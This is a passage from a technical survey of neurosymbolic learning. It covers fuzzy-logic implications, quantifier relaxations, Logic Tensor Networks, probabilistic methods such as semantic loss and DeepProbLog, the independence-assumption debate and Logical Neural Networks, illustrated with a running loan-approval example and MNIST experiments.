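| 0.6 and 0.5 | Gödel (R) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
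| 0.6 and 0.5 | Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0 | Reichenbach | 0.9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0 | Goguen | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 and 0 | Gödel (R) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0 | Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |

### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

The derivative of the Reichenbach implication is a with respect to the conclusion c, and −(1 − c) with respect to the condition a. These derivatives match two classical inferences. Under the rule "all ravens are black", training pushes the system harder to call an object black when it is more confident that the object is a raven (modus ponens). Training also pushes it harder to stop calling the object a raven when it is more confident that the object isn't black (modus tollens).

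Training lowers the truth value of "raven", a, and raises that of "black", c, at the same time. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that an object starting at 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black could end at 0.3 for raven and 1 for black. To check this, let u = 1 − c, so the truth value of the rule is 1 − au. Training in very small steps lowers a at rate u and lowers u at rate a, which keeps a² − u² constant. This difference starts at 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so when u reaches 0, a is √0.11, or about 0.33. Training on the rule has therefore changed the object from probably a raven to probably not one.

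If training instead starts at 0.5 for raven and 0.4 for black, raven falls to 0 before black reaches 1, and black stops at about 0.67. The rule is then fully true of this object only because its condition is false.

The cover of Van Krieken's doctoral thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), presents the problem as a parable. A learner describes a white raven in an oak tree, and its supervisors, who know that ravens are black, reply "Thou are not a raven." Much later, the learner reports only black ravens. The supervisors are satisfied, although something about the bird at the top left still looks wrong.

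However, denying the condition is often the right correction. When a network classifies something as a non-black raven, it may have the colour, the species or both wrong, or the bird may be a real exception. Most things are neither ravens nor black, so a mistake about the species is the most likely explanation. The supervisors in the parable chose this explanation, but it was wrong in their case.

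The rule's truth value does not show which correction training has made, because a black raven and a white shoe both fully satisfy "IF raven THEN black". A network that has found a thousand black ravens and one white raven gets the same score as one that has found a thousand white shoes and one white raven. Van Krieken and colleagues connect this to Carl Hempel's raven paradox, in which a white shoe counts as evidence that all ravens are black.

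### Misplaced gradients and the sigmoidal implication

The Goguen implication has a worse problem. For the object that is almost certainly not a raven, its derivative is 10 with respect to black and 0 with respect to raven. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise the value for black on the objects least likely to be ravens. The Gödel R-implication never lowers the value of the condition. R-implications also give no gradient whenever a ≤ c, which covers at least half of all possible inputs. For example, an object at 0.499 for raven and 0.5 for black gets no gradient from the rule, even though both values are about as uncertain as they can be.

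The Reichenbach implication distributes its gradient more sensibly, but the gradient can still be large where the rule is already satisfied. When raven and black are both 0, the rule is fully true, yet the derivative with respect to raven is −1. Since most objects lie near this corner, much of the training signal only pushes down raven values that are already close to 0.

To correct this imbalance, van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implication. It passes the truth value I of another implication through an S-shaped curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In its simpler form, with the logistic function σ, it is

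((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

The designer chooses the steepness, s. At s = 9, the curve's slope is about 0.1 at both ends and 2.3 in the middle. This cuts the gradient to about a tenth for an object the model already confidently classifies as a non-raven, and more than doubles it for objects for which the rule is about half true.

The curve multiplies the derivatives for raven and black by the same factor, so it does not change the path that a single object's truth values follow. The object that started at 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black still ends near 0.33 and 1 if training adjusts its truth values directly. The sigmoidal implication changes which objects dominate training, but training can still satisfy the rule just as easily by lowering the truth value of the condition.

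### FOR ALL over examples with exceptions

Over a finite set of examples, FOR ALL is a long AND, so any t-norm can serve. Another option is an average that gives extra weight to failures. For truth values x₁ to xₙ, the generalized mean error is

1 − ((1/n) × Σ(1 − xᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the FOR ALL formula is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. EXISTS uses the generalized mean, ((1/n) × Σxᵢ^p)^(1/p), which approaches the maximum as p grows. At p = 1 the two formulas are the same, so if xᵢ is how black raven i is, "all ravens are black" and "some raven is black" get the same value.

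Real rules have exceptions. Van Krieken and colleagues imagine a raven drenched in red paint, which breaks the rule that all ravens are black. Suppose the rule is 0.9 true of 99 objects but only 0.05 true of the hundredth, because the network correctly classifies it as a red raven. The versions of FOR ALL treat this exception very differently.

| FOR ALL | Truth value | Share of the gradient on the exception |
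|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | 100% |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | no gradient for any object |
| Product, trained through its logarithm | 0.0000015 | 15% |
| Mean error, p = 1 | 0.89 | 1% |
| Mean error, p = 2 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Mean error, p = 20 | 0.25 | almost 100% |

Any gradient on the painted raven is harmful, because it trains the network to treat red as black or to classify the bird as not a raven. But a low truth value can also come from an ordinary mistake, which training should correct. None of these functions distinguishes exceptions from mistakes, so a lower p protects exceptions only by also weakening the correction of mistakes. In practice, training also evaluates FOR ALL on small batches, so a rule's measured truth value depends on which examples are in the batch.

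### A test on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of only 1% of the training images. The network learned from labels on those images and only from rules on the rest. One set of rules used a predicate for each digit and a predicate same(x, y), meaning that images x and y show the same digit. For example, if x and y are both zeros, then same(x, y) holds, and if x is a zero and same(x, y) holds, then y is a zero.

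Without any rules, the network reached 95.18% accuracy. The first experiments took every operator from one family.

| Family | Accuracy with S-implication (%) | Accuracy with R-implication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

The product with the Reichenbach implication clearly performed best. Of the seven R-implications tested, four scored below the baseline. Two others, not in the table, only matched it because their FOR ALL gave no gradient throughout the run. The comparison favours the product somewhat, since the rules had ten times the weight in its loss that they had in the others. The study gives a margin only for the baseline (±0.204 points), so gaps of a few tenths mean little.

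Measurements of the gradients support the theory better than the accuracies alone do. With the Reichenbach implication, 8% of the gradient went to conclusions, and 72% of that pushed towards the true answer. With Goguen, 62% went to conclusions, but only 4% of that pushed towards the true answer, less than the roughly 10% expected from random guessing.

The researchers then varied one operator at a time. Replacing the log-product FOR ALL with the minimum lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 86.6%. They also compared two implications in a test relevant to the raven problem. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel R-implications have the same derivative for the conclusion, but only Łukasiewicz can also lower the condition's truth value. Accuracy was 96.0% with Łukasiewicz and 90.5% with Gödel, so preventing the system from denying conditions made it much worse. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore recommend using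 modus tollens.

The best results came from mixing operators from different families. The researchers combined the log-product for FOR ALL, a generalized mean with p = 1.5 for EXISTS, Yager operators for AND and OR, and the sigmoidal implication. They also switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm, because the best configurations did better with it. On the rules above, a mix of this kind reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 96.9% with the plain Reichenbach implication instead of the sigmoidal one. Accuracy was 97.7% on a second set of rules, about pairs of digits that sum to 9, and 98.0% with both sets together, which removes more than half of the baseline's errors.

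Mixing operators breaks more of the usual laws of logic. For the object that scores 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black, the mixed system gives "IF raven THEN black" a truth value of 0.87 but "NOT raven OR black" only 0.72. The mixture is also sensitive to changes in its operators. On the sum-to-9 rules, replacing its Yager AND and OR with the product versions reduced accuracy to 20.3%, although a system built entirely from product operators scored 96.1%.

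Even the best mixture was less accurate than methods that use no logic. Van Krieken and colleagues cite Ladder Networks, which reached 98.9% accuracy from only 100 labelled images. Their own experiments show how the operators behave on one small, clean problem where every rule is always true, but a lender's rules would rarely be that reliable.

### Logic Tensor Networks

The best-known system built from these pieces is Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016. The designer writes the rules, which stay fixed during training. Each object is a list of numbers, and each predicate is usually a neural network that returns a truth value for the object. The system evaluates every rule with relaxed connectives and quantifiers, combines the results into one satisfaction score, and trains the networks to raise that score. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning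 for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, the objects can be loan applications and one predicate means "approved".

Suppose the lender's LTN has two rules: approve everyone who repaid, and IF recent_default(x) THEN NOT approve(x). One past applicant defaulted shortly before applying but repaid the new loan. The network's recent_default value for her is 0.6. The first rule pushes her approve value towards 1. As "NOT approve" falls to 0, the derivative of the Reichenbach implication with respect to recent_default approaches −1, so training lowers recent_default. Both rules become fully true when her recent_default value reaches 0, even though she did default.

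Labels for recent_default would counter that pressure for the applicants who have them. Without such labels, the predicate's meaning drifts even though the rule's wording stays the same, which threatens the premise that symbols mean what their names suggest. An auditor could not detect this drift from a high satisfaction score. As with DL2, the rules apply only during training.

*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extended LTN to structured data. Standard LTN treats data as a flat collection of objects. In sLTN, rules can also refer to positions, such as time steps or the nodes of a graph, and to relations between them. The running example is a video of a digit being drawn, with the rule that if the digit is complete in one frame, it is complete in the next.

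The relation "next" works as a guard, which restricts FOR ALL to certain cases. When a guard comes from fixed data, training can't satisfy the rule by making the guard false. If a lender took recent_default from credit records and wrote "FOR ALL x with a recent default, NOT approve(x)", training could change only approve. sLTN also allows soft guards, which weight each case by a number from 0 to 1. If a trained network supplies those weights, training can raise the rule's truth value by lowering the weights of cases that break it. Suppose two cases have equal weight, and one satisfies the rule completely while the other breaks it completely. With p = 2, FOR ALL has a truth value of 0.29. Halving the weight of the failing case raises it to 0.42, though neither decision has changed.

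A single satisfaction score can rise while one rule is poorly satisfied, because other rules make up for it. sLTN adds an option to compute a separate gradient for each rule and combine the gradients in a way that reduces conflicts between rules. It also reports how well each rule holds at every training step, which would be useful in an audit log. For evaluation, it has a setting with hard operators that match Boolean logic exactly on inputs of 0 and 1.

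The default IF-THEN in sLTN is still Goguen, paired with the mean error at p = 2 for FOR ALL. Rinaldi and Serafini say this follows common practice in LTN. The pairing could make the misplaced gradient worse. Suppose the near-certain non-raven scores 0.1 for raven and 0 for black, and a likely raven scores 0.9 and 0.2. Under the default formulas, the push to call the non-raven black is about 12 times as strong as the push on the likely raven. With the Reichenbach implication, which a designer can select instead, the push on the non-raven is about 65 times weaker than the push on the likely raven. sLTN shifts inputs slightly away from 0 to avoid infinite derivatives, but this barely changes the comparison. Goguen's poor scores on MNIST came from runs with the log-product, so we can't tell from them how it performs with this FOR ALL.

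Rinaldi and Serafini write that LTN studies of image interpretation consistently found better performance with rules than with data alone. They offer only illustrative examples for sLTN and say that systematic testing is still to come. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) extends the same family with one differentiable logic for both single moments and intervals of time.

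## Degrees of truth and probabilities

A truth value of 0.7 can be a degree of truth or a probability. Suppose an applicant has had 26 months of steady pay, and the threshold predicate in the loan rule gives her 0.73 for stable_income. Nobody doubts how long she has been paid, so this number is a degree of truth, which measures how well 26 months fits the word "stable". Now suppose a neural network reads her bank statements and outputs 0.7 for recent_default. She either defaulted or she didn't, so this number is most naturally read as the probability that she did.

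An auditor needs to know whether a system reports probabilities or degrees of truth, because she has to check them differently. She can test probabilities against records. If the network gives a group of applicants a 0.7 probability of default, about 70% of them should turn out to have defaulted. The average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy is its calibration error. She can't test a degree of truth this way, and can only judge whether the lender's scale for "stable" is reasonable.

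Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. A designer can choose among many relaxations of AND for degrees of truth, but the meaning of a probability limits how it combines with others. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that receives the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. If the events are independent, both occur with probability 0.14. A generic network can learn to combine them in some other way, and its answer can still be wrong even if its output is forced to lie between 0 and 1.

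### When the product gives a probability

The probabilities of two atoms do not determine the probability that both are true. Suppose an applicant has a stable income with probability 0.9 and no recent default with probability 0.7. The probability that both hold could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The Łukasiewicz AND gives the lowest possible value, 0.6, and the minimum gives the highest, 0.7. The product gives 0.63, which is correct if the atoms are independent, meaning that learning the truth of one does not change the probability of the other. That assumption is doubtful for loans, since people who lose a steady income probably default more often.

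The product operators also give wrong probabilities when a formula repeats an atom. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a stable income (a) and either a guarantor (b) or a deposit (c). This rule has the form "a AND (b OR c)". If the atoms are independent and each has probability 0.5, the product operators give 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is correct. For the equivalent formula "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)", they give 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. This is too high because the relaxed OR treats its two halves as independent, although both depend on a. With a cut-off of 0.4, the lender would refuse this applicant under the first formula and approve her under the second.

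### Counting worlds

Weighted model counting gives the correct probability for either wording. It works in four steps:

1. List every world, meaning every way to make each atom true or false.
2. Give each world a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its true atoms and 1 minus the probabilities of its false ones.
3. Keep the worlds in which the formula is true.
4. Add their weights.

The table shows this for atoms at 0.5 each and for an applicant with 0.9 for stable income, 0.4 for a guarantor and 0.2 for a deposit.

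| Stable income | Guarantor | Deposit | Formula | Weight, all at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 0.125 | 0.072 |
| true | true | false | true | 0.125 | 0.288 |
| true | false | true | true | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| true | false | false | false | 0.125 | 0.432 |
| false | any | any | false | 0.5 in total | 0.1 in total |

The probabilities of the worlds that satisfy the formula add up to 0.375 in one case and 0.468 in the other. Equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds and therefore have the same probability, so a clerk who deletes a redundant condition can no longer change who gets a loan.

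The total is also smooth. For the second applicant, its derivatives are 0.52 for stable income, 0.72 for the guarantor and 0.54 for the deposit, so training can adjust all three predicates. Within each world, the rule is still Boolean. Marra and colleagues therefore list as a misconception about the field the belief that the symbolic part of a system must be differentiable. Training needs only the gradient for the networks that supply the probabilities.

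Like the product AND, an exact probability can still round to a different answer than the crisp rule gives, because two independent atoms that each round to true may be unlikely to both be true.

### Semantic loss and DeepProbLog

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), by Xu and colleagues, defines the semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a rule. The loss is 0 when the rule is certain to hold, and it grows as that probability falls.

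Xu and colleagues used this loss to learn from unlabelled pictures, where the designer still knows that exactly one label is right. Suppose the network gives three labels the independent probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that exactly one is true is 0.378 + 0.108 + 0.028, or about 0.51, so the loss is about 0.67. The derivatives of that probability with respect to the three label probabilities are 0.29, −0.22 and −0.26, so training raises the leading label's probability and lowers the other two. This reinforces the network's current guess, which helps only if that guess is usually right. Xu and colleagues reported results at or near the best of the time on three standard picture collections.

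Semantic loss usually applies only during training. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses the rules when the trained system runs. It extends ProbLog, a language for writing logic programs in which some facts have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, neural networks supply some of those probabilities, and the program computes the probability of each answer.

Its best-known test is MNIST addition, in which the system is given images of two handwritten digits and is trained only on their sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "7", and the second 0.6 for "2" and 0.4 for "3". Of the possible pairs, only 1 + 2 makes 3, so a sum of 3 has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If 3 is the right answer, training raises the probability of "1" for the first image and "2" for the second, even though neither digit was labelled.

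Because the rules remain when the system runs, a person can trace which atoms led to a decision and correct a wrong one. Marra and colleagues note that such a trace is faithful to the explicit reasoning but does not explain how the network arrived at the atoms. For a lender, the trace would support the premise that the displayed rule is the one that runs, but would not show whether recent_default means what its name suggests.

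### The cost of counting

Three atoms have eight worlds, and each additional atom doubles the number, so thirty atoms have more than a billion. Exact counting is #P-hard, so no known method is fast for every formula. Many systems therefore compile a formula once into an arithmetic circuit and reuse the circuit for every case. For the guarantor rule, the circuit could compute a × (b + (1 − b) × c). The parts it multiplies share no atoms, and the parts it adds can never be true together, so ordinary arithmetic gives the exact probability: 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.468. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some formulas the circuit is exponentially large.

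Several methods speed up the count. KLay still counts exactly but reorganises circuits to run in parallel on graphics processors. EXAL samples worlds that would explain the right answer and reweights them. A-NeSI trains extra neural networks to predict the result of the count. DPNL searches the worlds step by step, and its approximate version, ApproxDPNL, stops early with guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability.

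The choice between bounding the count and predicting it with a neural network matters for an audit. If a lender's cut-off is 0.5 and the guaranteed bounds are 0.62 and 0.71, the decision is settled even though the count is unfinished, because both bounds are above the cut-off. If a neural network predicts the count, the auditor also has to measure how often the network's answers agree with the rule's.

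Accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports that A-NeSI added pairs of 15-digit numbers correctly 76.8% of the time, close to the 79.0% of an exact method called PLIA. Another system, Scallop, ran out of time. In finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 30 × 30 map, however, A-NeSI averaged only 17.1% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for EXAL.

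### Not both red and green

Counting needs a probability for every world. A network could output these probabilities directly, but their number doubles with each new atom. Most systems instead output one probability per atom and multiply to get the probability of each world, which assumes that the atoms are independent once the input is known.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a traffic light and the rule that red and green are never both on. Suppose that, given a camera image, it is equally likely that only red or only green is on. The table compares these probabilities with two sets of independent outputs.

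| Belief | Only red | Only green | Neither | Both | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-fifty doubt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent, red 0.5 and green 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Independent, red 0.5 and green 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the outputs r for red and g for green are independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg. This equals 1 only if r or g is 0, which means the system has ruled out one of the lights. A small difference between the initial outputs determines which light is ruled out. For example, if training adjusts the outputs directly and starts from 0.6 for red and 0.5 for green, green falls to 0 while red stops at about 0.33. The arithmetic is the same as in the raven example, because 1 − rg is also the Reichenbach value of "IF red THEN NOT green".

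A lender could run into the same problem. Suppose a monthly payment into an applicant's account is either wages or a gift from a relative, and the bank statement does not show which. A system trained with the rule that the payment cannot be both can end up ruling out wages entirely, and an auditor would see no sign that the choice was arbitrary.

The 2024 paper proves a general version of this result. If the outputs are independent, atoms whose probability is not exactly 0 or 1 can be true or false in any combination. A rule is therefore certain to hold only if the atoms fixed at 0 or 1 already guarantee it. More restrictive rules require the system to fix more atoms.

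This also makes training harder. For "exactly one of red and green", the only perfect solutions are red alone and green alone. A system that has settled on the wrong one can reach the other only if the loss first rises. MNIST addition also has isolated solutions like these. If a model can represent any distribution over worlds, the loss is convex in that distribution, so its minima are connected and training can't get stuck in a separate local minimum.

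One possible defence is to discard the forbidden world and rescale the others. If each light starts at 0.5, the three remaining worlds each get a probability of one third, which expresses doubt reasonably. Van Krieken and colleagues answer that training on the semantic loss still pushes the original outputs towards a solution that rules out one of the lights.

### The dispute over negative examples

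Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training examples instead. The 2024 analysis considered only cases that obey the rule. They argued that in ordinary use a system also sees cases labelled as violations and learns to give the rule a low probability in those cases.

They tested this in DeepProbLog with a handwritten 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. The system learned only from whether each pair obeyed "not both". When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, independent networks learned to recognise both digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the system labelled both lights as off in every picture, even when both were on. A single network with one output for each of the four worlds did badly even when violations were included, favouring the same world for every pair that obeyed the rule.

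Faronius and Dos Martires also argued that independent outputs do not limit what DeepProbLog can express, because it extends a Turing-complete language, in which a programmer can write any computation.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replied that this holds only if the programmer adds extra facts to the program, which in practice researchers don't do when they test systems on shared benchmarks with fixed programs. For example, a programmer can add a fact called coin with probability 0.5 and write "red IF coin" and "green IF NOT coin". This expresses the fifty-fifty doubt between red and green, but an auditor would find a fact in the program that refers to nothing on the road.

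Van Krieken and colleagues also argued that the traffic-light test was too easy. A pair labelled as a violation must be two 1s, so a model can learn from these pairs what a 1 looks like, and any other digit must be a 0.

One experiment used a task called XOR, in which the label records only whether two digits differ. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves all the labels unchanged, so the data cannot show which reading of the digits is right. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them had the digits swapped. Such a swap is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that fits the rules and labels although its predicates don't have their intended meanings. A system that reflected the uncertainty about the digits would give each reading a probability of 0.5, but independent outputs of 0.5 would also give each possible label a probability of 0.5.

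The researchers also tested models without the independence assumption. The joint model has one output per world. The autoregressive model predicts one digit, then uses that prediction to predict the other. Some runs used the semantic loss, and others used a "uniform" loss that rewards equal probability for every world that fits the label.

| Model and loss | Traffic lights: digits correct (%) | Traffic lights: calibration error | XOR: digits correct (%) | XOR: calibration error |
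|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, semantic | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

All five methods predicted over 99% of the labels correctly on both tasks. On XOR, no method can be expected to get more than about half the digits right on average, so calibration is the useful comparison. Dropping independence did not improve calibration on XOR until the researchers also changed the loss, and the uniform loss made the autoregressive model worse on traffic lights. Independent outputs are therefore adequate when the labels determine what each atom means, but otherwise the system can be confidently wrong about the atoms while still predicting the labels accurately.

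### Models that drop the assumption

BEARS, by Marconato and colleagues, averages several models with independent outputs. If half of them assign probability 1 to only red being on and the other half assign probability 1 to only green being on, the average gives each case a probability of one half. However, the number of models needed to cover all the possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of atoms.

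*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* avoids this by revealing the atoms in stages. The network starts with every atom hidden and predicts them as if they were independent. After some atoms have definite values, it predicts the rest again given those values. For the traffic light, it might reveal red as on half the time. It would then predict that green is off if red is on, and on if red is off. To reach a decision, the system samples several worlds this way, applies the ordinary program to each, and takes the most common answer.

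Van Krieken and colleagues compared it with DeepProbLog and with BEARS built from DeepProbLog models. In MNIST Half, the training sums leave some digits ambiguous. For instance, if 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 are the only sums that involve these digits, a system that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets the right totals. In BDD-OIA, a driving task, the system identifies objects in dashcam pictures and uses rules to decide what the car may do.

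| Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half: digits correct (%) | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST Half: sums correct on new combinations (%) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| BDD-OIA: score for actions (F1, out of 100) | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| BDD-OIA: score for concepts (F1, out of 100) | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA: calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

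The MNIST Half figures are for the better calibrated of two versions of the diffusion model. The gains on that test are large, but on real driving pictures the model was slightly worse than BEARS at identifying concepts, and both scores were low. Its clearer advantage is that it scales to larger problems. It found the route with the lowest total weight on 97.4% of the 30 × 30 maps. However, its training relies on approximations, and it scales only if the program compiles into an efficient circuit or the answer splits into parts that can be checked separately using samples. Because the final answer is a vote among random samples, a borderline applicant could get different decisions on different runs.

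*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) keeps independent outputs and changes the training objective. The method adds expert rules that make some worlds less likely without excluding them. For example, a world with both lights on might keep 14% of its weight. The method then divides the weight of the worlds that fit the label by the weight of all worlds. This makes mistakes in the rules less harmful. If an expert wrongly adds that the lights can never both be off, a strict system gives zero probability to any label that requires that world, and training gets no gradient from those cases. The soft version only reduces the world's weight. Song and Hoehndorf found that the extra rules help only when they resolve an ambiguity the labels leave open.

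## Weights inside a rule

So far, the loan rule has given a recent default and an unstable income equal weight. Logical Neural Networks (LNN), an IBM design by Riegel and colleagues, give each atom in a rule its own weight, which a lender can learn from repayment data. But training can lower a weight so far that its atom no longer affects the decision.

### One neuron for each connective

An LNN has one neuron for every atom and one for every connective in the rules, so its wiring follows the written formulas. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the value of an AND neuron is

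f(β − Σwᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

Here 1 − xᵢ is how far input i falls short of fully true, and the nonnegative weight wᵢ multiplies that shortfall. The bias β, also trainable, sets how much total shortfall the neuron tolerates. The function f limits the result to between 0 and 1. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary Łukasiewicz AND. OR follows from De Morgan's law, and the neuron for "IF a THEN c" computes a weighted "NOT a OR c".

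Suppose the loan rule has β = 1.2 and a weight of 1.3 on both stable_income and NOT recent_default. An applicant with a stable income and a recent default has a full shortfall on the second input, so the rule computes 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, which f raises to 0.

Suppose a neural network gives another applicant 1 for stable_income and an uncertain 0.5 for recent_default. Her score is 1.2 − 0.65 = 0.55. If she repays, training should raise her score. The derivative of the score with respect to the weight on recent_default is −0.5, so gradient descent lowers that weight. After enough cases like hers, it might fall to 0.2.

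| stable_income | recent_default | Boolean rule | Score, both weights 1.3 | Score, second weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | approve | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | refuse | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | refuse | 0 | 0 |

The applicant with a stable income and a recent default now scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron's output now always equals stable_income, although the printed rule still includes "AND NOT recent_default". With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender would have begun approving such applicants once the weight fell below 0.7.

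The bias can change the rule's meaning even more. If both weights are 1 and β rises from 1 to 2, the formula becomes f(x₁ + x₂), which is the Łukasiewicz OR.

### Constraints that keep a neuron an AND

To prevent such drift, Riegel and colleagues limit the weights and the bias. The designer picks a threshold α between ½ and 1, then counts values of at least α as true and values of at most 1 − α as false. At α = 0.9, an AND neuron has to meet two conditions:

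- One false input must make the AND false. The hardest case is an input of 0.1 when all the others are 1, so every weight must satisfy β − 0.9wᵢ ≤ 0.1.
- If all the inputs are true, the AND must be true. The hardest case is when they are all 0.9, so β − 0.1(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ 0.9.

For any α, the conditions are β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α and β − (1 − α)Σwᵢ ≥ α. De Morgan's law gives the matching conditions for OR.

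With β = 1.2, each weight must be at least 1.22 and their sum at most 3. The original pair of 1.3 and 1.3 passes. A weight of 0.2 fails, because 1.2 − 0.18 is 1.02, far above the limit of 0.1. During training, an algorithm such as projected gradient descent moves the weights back into the permitted region after each step. The conditions would also be easy to audit, because an auditor makes only n + 1 comparisons for an AND of n atoms instead of checking all 2ⁿ rows of a truth table.

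Long rules need large weights, however. At α = 0.9, an AND of eight atoms needs weights of at least 8 and a bias of at least 7.3. The neuron is then so steep that lowering one input from 0.9 to 0.8, with the others at 0.9, takes the output from 0.9 to 0.1. For nine atoms, no weights satisfy both conditions, because a rule with n atoms needs an α larger than n/(n + 1).

The conditions also don't cover inputs between 0.1 and 0.9. With the original weights, the applicant from earlier sections, who has 0.9 for stable_income and 0.3 for recent_default, scores 1.2 − 0.13 − 0.39 = 0.68. Suppose training moves β to 1.3 and the weights to 1.35 and 2.6, which meets both conditions. Her score falls to 0.385, so a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would now refuse her. The rule's truth table is unchanged, but the decision no longer agrees with the crisp rule, which approves her.

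### Letting a weight reach zero

These conditions rule out a weight of zero. At α = 0.9, the second condition requires β to be at least 0.9, so the first requires every weight to be at least 0.89. An input with zero weight couldn't make the conjunction false, as AND requires. But designers may want training to drop an atom that turns out to be irrelevant.

Riegel and colleagues offer two ways to allow this. One adds a nonnegative slack variable sᵢ, which loosens the first condition to β − 0.9wᵢ − sᵢ ≤ 0.1, and training applies a penalty proportional to sᵢwᵢ. With β = 1.2, a weight w below 1.22 needs a slack of at least 1.1 − 0.9w, so the penalty is proportional to w(1.1 − 0.9w). This is 0 when w is 0, rises to about 0.34 near w = 0.61, and returns to 0 at w = 1.22. The penalty therefore pushes each weight either towards zero or towards the size a proper AND requires. A weight of 0.2 has a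 penalty of 0.18 and can remain if it improves predictions enough. The designer sets the strength of the penalty.

The other way is a tailored activation function, which changes the shape of f as the weights change. For an AND neuron, let W be the sum of the weights and M the largest weight. The neuron adds up wᵢxᵢ and converts the total to a truth value along straight lines between four points:

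| Weighted total | Truth value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| W − αM | 1 − α |
| αW | α |
| W | 1 |

This method needs neither constraints nor slack variables, and with α below 1 it always provides a gradient. Riegel and colleagues write that it guarantees classical results for classical inputs. That is true when the weights are equal, but it can fail when they differ. At α = 0.9 and with both weights at 1.3, an applicant with a stable income and a definite default scores 0.09, which counts as false. If the second weight is 0.2, she scores 0.86. A fully false input is certain to make the AND false only if its weight is at least α times the largest weight. With a cut-off of 0.5, she gets the loan once the default's weight is below about 53% of the income's.

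Riegel and colleagues defend this behaviour in an appendix. They argue that a low weight should mean low influence, and that an atom with a tiny weight should not be able to overturn a decision. This is sensible for prediction, but it brings back the original problem for anyone who reads only the words of the rule.

They also suggest setting α to 1 in regulated settings, where people may need the rules to stay fixed. The gradient is then zero for definite inputs, but an applicant with a value of 0.3 for recent_default can still change the weights, so this setting alone would not freeze the loan rule.

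### Upper and lower bounds

Each neuron in an LNN stores two numbers, a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. Together they distinguish missing information from conflicting information, which a single truth value of 0.5 cannot do. At α = 0.9, the main states are:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example for recent_default |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 or more | 0.9 or more | The credit record lists a default |
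| False | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less | A complete record lists none |
| Unknown | 0.1 or less | 0.9 or more | The lender has no record |
| Contradiction | above the upper bound | below the lower bound | Two sources disagree |

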